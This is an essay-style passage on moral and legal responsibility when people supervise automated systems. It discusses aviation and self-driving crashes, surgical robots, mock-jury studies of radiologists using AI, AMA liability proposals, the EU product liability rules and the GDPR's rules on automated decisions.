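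Hardwig (1985) wrote about human experts in *Epistemic Dependence*, but his argument could serve as a reply. He holds that people can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think an expert has it. He cites a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was calculated. Because people who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, Hardwig concludes that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to an acknowledged expert, except for reasons such as the expert's bias or dishonesty. The principle of trust in Swiss and German criminal law makes a related allowance for relying on colleagues.

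If this applies to machines, Herbert's choice need not be arbitrary, because he can follow whichever of them has the better record. Baum and colleagues concede that this is sometimes possible, but reply that the records may be equally good, and that a record is hard to establish for tasks like hiring, where it may never become clear who the best applicant was. So a radiologist whose software has done well in large trials has a good answer to their argument, but Herbert may not.

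Hardwig's argument is difficult to extend to opaque machines. He says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence, but the people who test an opaque system know only how often its answers are right, not why a particular answer should be. A human expert can also consider a layperson's objection and explain why it fails. If the machine cannot do this, the supervisor has to judge the objection alone. Hardwig's rule for laypeople also does not apply when the supervisor is an expert with information that the machine lacks, as the child-welfare workers were.

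A supervisor may be given reasons for a machine's decision and still not understand them. Explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model even when they exposed the bias. A hospital could still point to the explanation afterwards and insist that the doctor should have known, which would be unfair if most competent doctors would have missed the warning.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

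One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which stalled the plane. Recovering from the stall required lowering the nose. The nose eventually rose so high that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the warning started again. The controls also did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

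American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish does not claim that the pilots did everything right. The plane was high enough to recover, and lowering the nose is basic flying. She objects that the coverage gave too little weight to the people who designed a system that flew the plane almost all the time and then handed control to the pilots in an emergency.

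Elish sees the same pattern after the Uber crash. Within days, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the Volvo's own safety features were disabled while Uber's system was driving. Under the conditions set by Sterz and colleagues, whether the operator is excused depends partly on why she was looking down. If the task was too dull for anyone to stay alert, she may have lacked self-control. If she had chosen to watch a programme on her phone, as reports suggested, she was at fault, though Uber could be too.

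Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the fault, because the screen indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Elish thinks they also avoided blame because the story became public only after months of investigation. Her few cases cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame, but they are a good reason to delay judgment until investigators have examined the whole system.

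### How support tools change the feeling of responsibility

Supervisors may also misjudge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 online participants each supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action remained available in every flight except the last, when every action led to a crash.

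Participants with a single option chose more accurately and faster than the others, but felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less able to influence the outcome. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but were no more accurate. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing the sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

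The last flight casts some doubt on this. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants with six options felt more responsible than those with one. Their answers may partly reflect earlier crashes that they could have avoided. But people may feel responsible whenever they appear to have a choice. If so, a company could make its supervisors accept blame by giving them buttons that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such pseudo-choices.

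Participants also held the AI about as responsible as its developers. The paper's abstract reports that this judgment did not vary with the number of options, but its results show a difference between the groups with one option and six. Faas and colleagues worry that people who see the machine as a moral agent may assume it has already considered what is right. The experiment had no real consequences and measured only how responsible people felt, which may not match whether they are to blame.

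### One overdose in four versions

Suppose an opaque system recommends drug doses. In tests on similar patients, it recommended a safe dose 99.8% of the time, compared with 96% for doctors. A blood test would show whether a dose is too high for a patient, but takes an hour.

1. The system recommends a normal-looking dose, but this patient breaks the drug down unusually slowly. The doctor approves it without a blood test, and the patient is dizzy for a day.
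2. The facts are the same, except that the patient's file opens with a warning to halve the usual dose.
3. There is no warning, as in version 1, but the overdose is fatal. The patient could safely have waited an hour for the test.
4. The facts are as in version 3, except that the patient would have died within minutes without the drug.

None of the positions was written for this case, but their arguments suggest the following conclusions:

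| Position | 1. Hidden error | 2. Obvious error | 3. Grave, with time | 4. Grave, no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Possibly nobody is responsible | The doctor is responsible | The doctor is responsible, since a check was possible | Possibly nobody is responsible |
| Baum and colleagues | The doctor is not directly responsible for the overdose | The doctor is responsible, even without the system's reasons | The doctor is responsible, since the test would have revealed the error | The doctor is not directly responsible, and the gap may be acceptable |
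| Hardwig | Trust was rational | Trust was not rational, since the doctor had better evidence | Trust was rational, but that is no reason to skip the test | Trust was rational |
| Tracing | The hospital is to blame if it chose the system carelessly | The doctor is to blame, and the hospital too if it left no time to read files | The doctor is to blame, and the hospital too if it discouraged testing | Whoever wasted the available time is to blame |
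| Elish | Look beyond the doctor | The doctor had real control, but look at working conditions too | Find out whether the doctor was really free to order the test | Look beyond the doctor |

In version 1 the doctor has a justification. At an error rate of 0.2%, testing everyone would make 500 patients wait an hour to spare one of them a day of dizziness. If the hospital had concealed that nobody had tested the system on such patients, the doctor would have an excuse instead, and the hospital would be to blame.

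Version 2 leaves the doctor with no excuse, because the machine's record says little about a patient whose file contains a clear warning.

Trust in the machine is most easily mistaken for an excuse in version 3. The error is as well hidden and the machine as reliable as in version 1, but the same 500 hours of waiting would now save a life. The doctor did not know that the dose was wrong but could easily have found out. A hospital rule against the test would shift much of the blame to whoever made the rule.

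In version 4 the doctor again has a justification. Waiting for the test would have killed the patient, and the doctor's own choice of dose would have been 20 times as likely to be wrong as the machine's. The doctor knew enough to choose the best available action despite lacking the knowledge to spot the error.

### Overriding a right answer

Now suppose the system correctly recommends an unusually low dose. The doctor thinks it is a mistake and gives the usual dose, which harms the patient. If the doctor and the system err independently, the system is right in about 95% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. Hardwig's argument therefore counts against the doctor, who rejected the better source without a good reason. According to Baum and colleagues, a doctor who could use neither the system's reasons nor its record would have chosen arbitrarily and might not be directly responsible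 for the harm.

A doctor who knows the machine's track record and overrides it on a hunch has a weaker defence than one who follows it into a hidden error, because the first doctor chose the answer that was more likely to be wrong. If the first doctor had instead relied on a laboratory result that later turned out to belong to another patient, the override would still have been a mistake, but the doctor would have had a good reason for it. Blaming doctors for every failed override would also make them reluctant to object when they should. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors who must file a report after each override may let an output stand if they doubt they could explain their objection well.

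A real case of this kind happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the automatic safety system started emergency pumps. The operators believed there was too much water and shut the pumps off. Over a third of the reactor's core melted. A journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if they had not intervened.

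Elish points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from a related tank, which stayed full. They could have left the pumps running and presumably wanted to prevent an accident, but their instruments misled them about the state of the reactor. Shutting off the pumps was the wrong decision, but they had a good excuse, and much of the blame belongs to the people who designed the control room.

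## Legal excuses for drivers, surgeons and doctors

Whether the law excuses a person for trusting a machine depends mainly on whether they were negligent. The legal test, like the moral one, depends on what the person could have known and done. But courts compare the person with a careful member of the same profession, and someone may have to pay compensation even if nobody deserves punishment.

### Negligence and permitted risk

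The Swiss criminal code defines negligence in Article 12. As De Snaijer explains in *Trusting Robots*, a person is negligent if they ignore or fail to consider the consequences of their conduct because they did not take enough care. How much care is enough depends on the circumstances and the person's abilities.

The reference to abilities does not excuse an incompetent surgeon, because Swiss courts expect surgeons to have the knowledge and skill of their specialty at the time of the operation. A surgeon who lacks these must decline the operation or call in a specialist, and is at fault for taking on the task if it goes wrong. A surgeon who operates with a robot without having learned to use it therefore cannot plead ignorance of its warning signals. This resembles what philosophers call tracing, in which blame for a mistake is traced back to an earlier choice.

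The law does not expect superhuman performance. Some patients die in surgery however careful everyone is, and Swiss law treats this as a permitted risk, one that society accepts because the activity does more good than harm. Suppose a common operation kills one patient in 500 even when the surgeon does everything right. A surgeon is not negligent just because a patient dies, unless they added to the danger, for example by skipping a routine check.

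AI complicates negligence, which depends on what a person could foresee. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, ask whether a driver must have been able to foresee the particular accident or only a general risk of harm. Everyone who switches on a self-driving car knows that it might crash one day, so if foreseeing a general risk were enough, every user would be negligent after every crash. If the driver had to foresee the particular malfunction, hardly any user would be negligent. Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases in which no one can be found liable under the usual elements of negligence.

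Permitted risk is a partial solution. If society accepts the risk that a machine will sometimes fail, a user who knows of that risk is negligent only if they also broke a rule or missed a sign that something was wrong in the particular case.

Giannini and Kwik reject the simpler solution of requiring a person to watch the machine at all times. They argue that it conflicts with what is known about human attention and often cancels out the benefits of automation. Bainbridge's work on how quickly attention fades supports their point about attention. Most careful people would fail to meet such a duty, so failing to meet it is weak evidence of carelessness.

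### Why a surgeon may trust a colleague but not a robot

The principle of trust began in road traffic law. A driver who has right of way may expect other drivers to give way, and need not slow down at every side street in case one of them doesn't. Swiss courts now apply the principle to medicine too. A surgeon may expect the anaesthetist to do their job properly, and is generally not responsible if they don't.

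The trust ends when there are concrete signs that it is misplaced. A surgeon who notices a colleague's error has to intervene. The surgeon must also choose suitable assistants and nurses, instruct them and monitor their work. But De Snaijer stresses that the law does not require the surgeon to control them constantly.

No Swiss statute or court decision clearly settles whether the principle covers robots. De Snaijer considers it safe to assume that it does not, because courts have applied it only to people and a robot cannot be guilty of a crime. An anaesthetist who betrays the surgeon's trust is responsible, but if a robot failed, there might be nobody else to hold responsible, so the law leaves the responsibility with the surgeon.

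This is reasonable for a robot like DaVinci, which is essentially a more sophisticated scalpel that the surgeon controls completely with joysticks and pedals. A surgeon quoted in the Swiss press thought it took at least 15 operations at the console to become familiar with the robot and 50 more to master it.

Other robots do part of the work themselves. STAR stitches soft tissue, adjusting to unexpected movements, and needed no human help in 60% of cases. CARLO cuts bone with a laser according to the surgeon's plan and uses sensors to check that the operation is going smoothly. The surgeon must watch such a robot, intervene if it is about to cause harm, and be able to finish the operation without it. The surgeon must also be able to judge whether the robot's warnings are correct, and may overrule them only with a documented justification.

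De Snaijer argues that this asks too much. A surgeon who had to question every tiny movement would lose the time and precision that the robot is supposed to provide. Surgeons also risk prosecution if they use the robot and it injures someone, but they may be liable if they operate by hand when the robot would have been safer.

De Snaijer concludes that surgeons are currently liable for every injury unless the robot disobeys their instructions or breaks down completely. That seems too strong, because the same chapter accepts that surgeons are not negligent if a careful colleague could not have regained control in time. The real problem is probably that it is unclear how closely a surgeon has to watch the robot, which affects what a careful colleague would have done.

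### Trusting a certified robot

De Snaijer proposes extending the principle of trust to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe. Until a robot is certified, the surgeon should treat it with mistrust, much as a doctor keeps a closer eye on a new colleague. The CE mark, which indicates that a product meets European safety requirements, might be a suitable certificate. For surgical robots, an independent body has to issue it. Swiss law does not currently accept the CE mark as enough to protect the surgeon.

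Under the proposal, if a certified robot cuts too deep for half a second without warning, a surgeon who had checked the plan and was monitoring the operation would not be negligent for failing to stop it, unless the surgeon had seen a concrete sign of a fault, such as the same robot drifting off course that morning. The surgeon would still have to inform patients about the robot and its risks.

Letting surgeons trust a robot could leave nobody responsible for an injury, since the robot cannot be punished. De Snaijer's account suggests two replies to this objection. First, a malfunction may well be the fault of the manufacturer, who has to keep up with scientific knowledge and monitor products after selling them, or of whoever maintains the robot, who has to do so properly. Second, if everyone was careful, the injury may simply be part of the permitted risk of surgery, as when a patient dies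 of a known complication.

These replies are fairly convincing about punishment. If nobody was careless, blaming the surgeon only creates another moral crumple zone. But the person at fault within a manufacturer may be hard to find. Giannini and Kwik call this the problem of many hands, and criticise lawmakers for treating the producer of an AI system as a single entity. The injured patient also needs compensation, whether or not anyone goes to prison.

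A more serious problem is that a robot's certificate may be weak evidence of how it will perform on a particular patient. A robot can meet the safety requirements without being better than a surgeon, and it may not have been tested on patients with a rare bone disease. The surgeon should therefore trust the robot only for the uses for which it was certified and tested.

De Snaijer mainly considers robots that do not learn, and excludes pure software such as the radiologists' tools. The chapter ends by suggesting that surgeons should arguably be able to rely on a certified robot that learns, even if it acts unpredictably. That is harder to defend, because the robot may have changed since it was tested for certification.

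### Looking away at the wheel

Germany and the United Kingdom have written rules specifying when drivers may stop watching, a question De Snaijer finds unsettled for surgeons.

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, lets the driver of a highly or fully automated car turn their attention away from the road while the system is driving. But they must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system asks them to, or if they realise, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

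The German driver is therefore responsible for obvious errors but not for plausible ones. But a circumstance may be obvious only to someone who is looking. A driver who is legally allowed to read emails can hardly be blamed for missing a faded road sign, though they can be expected to notice other drivers sounding their horns or the car braking hard for no apparent reason. Courts will have to decide the cases in between, such as slowly thickening fog.

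Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person at the controls while an authorised car drives itself is the "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that result from the way the car drives. If the car issues a "transition demand", telling the person to take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed for the takeover runs out. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The person remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. In 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

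Suppose police officers are waving cars off a motorway and an automated car drives towards them without demanding a takeover. In Germany, a driver who sees the officers has to take over. In the United Kingdom, the user-in-charge's immunity does not depend on whether they noticed the officers. The UK rule is much easier to apply, because a court can check the car's records for a takeover demand instead of deciding what a person looking at a screen should have noticed. But it gives that person less reason under criminal law to prevent a crash they can see coming.

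Giannini and Kwik compared an earlier British proposal with approaches in France and Singapore, and found that clear lines between liability and immunity were a common feature. They recommend that regulators test transition demands on real people, and that users receive training and a licence. The tests matter because the line is fair only if people can take over in the time they have. A driver would be blamed without having had time to take control if the demand came as late as the Uber test car's warning.

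In both countries, the victim can still get compensation when the driver is excused. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries the vehicle causes, even if nobody was at fault, and must have insurance. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

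### The Uber operator and the Tesla driver

Neither rule would have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the Uber crash, whose job was to watch the road. The car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A year later, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

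The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious crashes in the United States, concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It also found that Uber had inadequate safety procedures, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about the complacency that automation causes. Because of the plea, no jury decided how much attention the law can reasonably expect from someone who spends hours watching a car that mostly drives itself.

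*Benavides v. Tesla* was about compensation, so the jury could divide responsibility. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

Autopilot only assists the driver, who has to supervise it. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much and had let them use it on roads it was not designed for. McGee told the jury that he had trusted the technology too much.

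In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

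The verdict shows that a driver's misplaced trust can make the manufacturer liable without excusing the driver. A jury's decision does not bind other courts, and the next jury could divide the responsibility differently. But dividing it seems fairer than the outcome in Arizona, where the only person charged with a crime was the operator in the driver's seat. A criminal court could not have assigned Uber a third of the guilt and reduced the operator's by the same amount, although a judge can consider other people's failings when sentencing.

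### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

There have been few malpractice trials about AI so far, so researchers have used invented ones. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment with 1,334 American adults in the journal *NEJM AI*. Each participant read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer and whom the patient's side was now suing. Bernstein and colleagues randomly varied what participants learned about AI and asked them whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. They counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff, with the following results:

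| What participants learned | Sided with the plaintiff over the brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff over the cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

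The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged it more harshly if the AI had found the problem. If the AI had also missed it, that gave the radiologist little protection unless participants learned how reliable the AI was. Giving them its error rates made a clear difference for the brain bleed, but the differences for the cancer were smaller and could have been due to chance.

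In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that never makes mistakes, and sympathise more with the radiologist once they learn that it does. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the AI's error rates.

It is less clear that those rates should excuse the radiologist. If half of a system's alarms are false, each alarm still means a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look at the scan again. The 50% rate shows that disagreeing with the AI was not absurd, but it does not show that the radiologist looked carefully enough.

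A later experiment with 282 participants tested whether a second look changed how people judged a radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist found no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice.

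Requiring radiologists to read every scan twice would probably make them look more careful in court, but the experiment did not test whether they would miss fewer bleeds. A hospital would have to measure how many bleeds they catch and decide whether any improvement was worth the extra time, as with other ways of making supervisors judge first.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021) applied the same approach to treatment decisions, using a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. Participants judged doctors less harshly for providing standard care and for accepting the AI's advice, and each had a separate effect. When the AI recommends nonstandard care, a doctor can have only one of these protections.

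All these participants judged written cases alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case together. Penn State notes that most American malpractice cases settle before reaching a jury, although lawyers presumably consider what a jury would do when they negotiate. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, point out that in some legal systems court-appointed experts, rather than lay jurors, determine liability. Such experts may know more about how often radiologists miss a bleed and how often the software raises a false alarm.

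### The pressure towards defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is treatment or testing that a doctor orders mainly to avoid being sued. The two radiology experiments suggest that AI could encourage it. Grayson Baird, who took part in both, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because others will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. Further tests then cause patients anxiety and discomfort, and everyone pays more for healthcare.

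We can show this with the kind of threshold used earlier for inductive risk. Suppose a needless follow-up test does 1 unit of harm and a missed bleed does 20. The radiologist should order the test if the chance of a bleed is above 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%. If the radiologist adds 80 units to the harm of a missed bleed for the threat of a lawsuit, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%. Tests ordered when the chance is between 1% and 4.8% protect the radiologist but do the patient more harm than good on average.

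The number of extra tests could be large because most alarms are false when a disease is rare. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* considers software that looks for aneurysms, weak spots in blood vessels that can burst. It assumes that 2% of patients have one and that the software detects 91.2% of aneurysms and correctly clears 83.5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, the software would raise about 18 correct alarms and 162 false ones. A radiologist who was afraid to dismiss any alarm would order extra tests for about nine healthy people for every patient with an aneurysm.

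Inexperienced readers in that study were more likely to recommend follow-up after a false alarm. The experiment was about automation bias, so they probably trusted the software rather than feared a lawsuit. In a hospital, it would be hard to tell these motives apart, because a doctor with either one would order the same test.

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about software for detecting brain bleeds. About half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two did when it contradicted their first impression. Only 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. So radiologists may see good reason to dismiss the kind of alarm that a jury would later blame them for ignoring.

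The disagreement may also leave a permanent record. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep the AI's findings on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could find them. The article also reports that fear of lawsuits affected more than 52% of breast radiologists in one survey. *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, a Medical Economics article about a brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, describes the doctor's position as "no-win", because others expect doctors to rely on opaque tools and still hold them fully accountable for the results.

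Fear of liability could also lead to too few tests. If the AI clears a scan and its error rate is low, jurors are more forgiving of a radiologist who agrees with it, so the radiologist has less to lose by ignoring a slight doubt. In both situations the radiologist is safest agreeing with the machine, which defeats the purpose of having a person check it. Nobody has shown how often this happens in practice, because these experiments measured jurors' judgments rather than radiologists' behaviour.

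### The American Medical Association's proposals

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the United States, wants to shift some liability away from doctors. In the autumn of 2026 it published an issue brief that gave doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. It argues that doctors cannot be the main safeguard against harm from AI tools when they have little say in how others build and introduce them, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the brief also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor.

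In November the AMA called for federal and state laws, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Its main requests were:

- Doctors should not be liable when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors should be responsible if they require doctors to use a particular product and it causes a harmful error.

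The case for the last proposal is strong, because a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has less control over the risk than the hospital that chose it. The AMA also gives the example of a system that bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, when the doctor may be unable to check what information it used.

Others think that the final responsibility should stay with the doctor. In Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, a speaker named Curtis takes this position and also calls for mandatory disclosure by developers. One argument is that the doctor is often the last person who can stop an obvious error, and may check less carefully without the threat of liability. The experiment by Skitka and colleagues gives this some support, because people who were accountable for their accuracy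 showed less automation bias. But it did not test the threat of a lawsuit, which may lead doctors to practice defensive medicine as well as to check more carefully.

How far the liability shield protects doctors depends on what "as intended" means. If a vendor's instructions tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses any error has arguably not used the product as intended, so the shield would not apply. If following the basic instructions is enough, the shield might protect a doctor who approves a normal dose for a patient whose file opens with a warning to halve it. A better law would protect doctors from liability only for errors that a competent doctor could not reasonably have noticed. Negligence law should already do this in principle, but the mock-jury experiments give doctors some reason to doubt that it will.

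Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility for an AI system's bad outcomes. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform, because faults in opaque systems are hard to find. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If the law shields doctors without giving someone else corresponding duties, patients could have nobody to sue. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors. If the law had also protected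 the doctors, the plaintiffs could not have won compensation from either.

### What European law shifts to manufacturers

The European Union chose to make manufacturers easier to sue instead of giving doctors immunity. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. The old rules will still cover much of the software hospitals already use.

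Under the directive, software, including AI, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example because of an update under its control or its failure to provide a necessary security update.

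Opacity would normally make a defect very hard to prove, so the directive helps claimants in two ways. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise.

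The manufacturer's liability to the victim is also not reduced when someone else contributed to the damage. If a defective system recommends an overdose and a careless doctor approves it, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover a share from the doctor under national law. The manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to the victim by contract either. Under these rules, the licence in the Alabama case would not have protected the developer by itself, although the developer could still have argued that a tool is not defective if its instructions tell doctors to make the final decision.

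These rules do not excuse the doctor, whose negligence is still judged under national law. They may reduce the pressure to blame the doctor, because the patient has another way to get compensation.

They also do not make manufacturers pay for every mistake. A system that recommends safe doses far more reliably than doctors do may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. A patient harmed by one of its remaining errors could then find that the doctor was not negligent and the product was not defective. The patient's claim against the manufacturer would be much stronger if it had concealed that nobody had tested the system on patients like this one. Otherwise, compensation would have to come from a scheme that pays regardless of fault, as compulsory car insurance does in Germany.

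## Legal excuses for officials, lawyers and company directors

A doctor who approves an overdose has made a decision, and a court can ask whether it was careless. It is less clear that a bank employee who turns down every applicant with a low credit score has decided anything. The distinction matters because European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision about them.

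### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on the contract or on consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the result. A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every refusal and arguing that the decisions were not "solely" automated.

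In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited when a company that supplies a credit score can say that the lender made the decision. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA, the German company that had supplied the credit score, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

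Otherwise, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court did not define how strong the score's influence must be. Frequent agreement with the score does not show how strong its influence is, but a bank could measure that by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Wisconsin bail experiment did.

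In February 2025 the same court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. A company can often work this out even for an opaque system, by changing an input and running the system again.

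### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with more permissive rules. According to Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*, these rules largely remove the general ban on automated decisions. Tight restrictions remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, the organisation must inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

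These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act does not define "meaningful", though ministers can specify what counts. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated assessment of someone's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Act's test for the intelligence services is much weaker. The rules on automation do not apply to their decisions if a person merely has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approved everything unread would meet that test, although this should not count as meaningful involvement under the general one.

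The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand the system's logic and limitations, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks do not make the unchecked cases human decisions.

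The office in the earlier example left about 8,400 minor cases unreviewed. Any that were legally significant would count as automated decisions. The office could still skip routine review of these cases, but it would have to tell the people concerned and have someone review a case if the person affected asked. That seems better than paying someone to approve all 10,000 cases without checking them, because the people who complain may know what the machine got wrong.

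The rules nevertheless give organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, because an organisation that passes off a hurried signature as meaningful involvement avoids all four safeguards. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's local councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that data protection law can also require such review. The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the concept of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

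In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need enough time, and permission to act on their view.

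A signature alone does little to show that a reviewer met the committee's standard. A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer would have some evidence of having judged independently. But an official should not fail the standard for giving weight to a system because its record is better than their own.

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee also objects that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and calls for an AI bill and a new regulator. The report's formal recommendations do not bind the government. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, there are 20 of them, including duties of due diligence for everyone in the supply chain.

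### What an official has to find out

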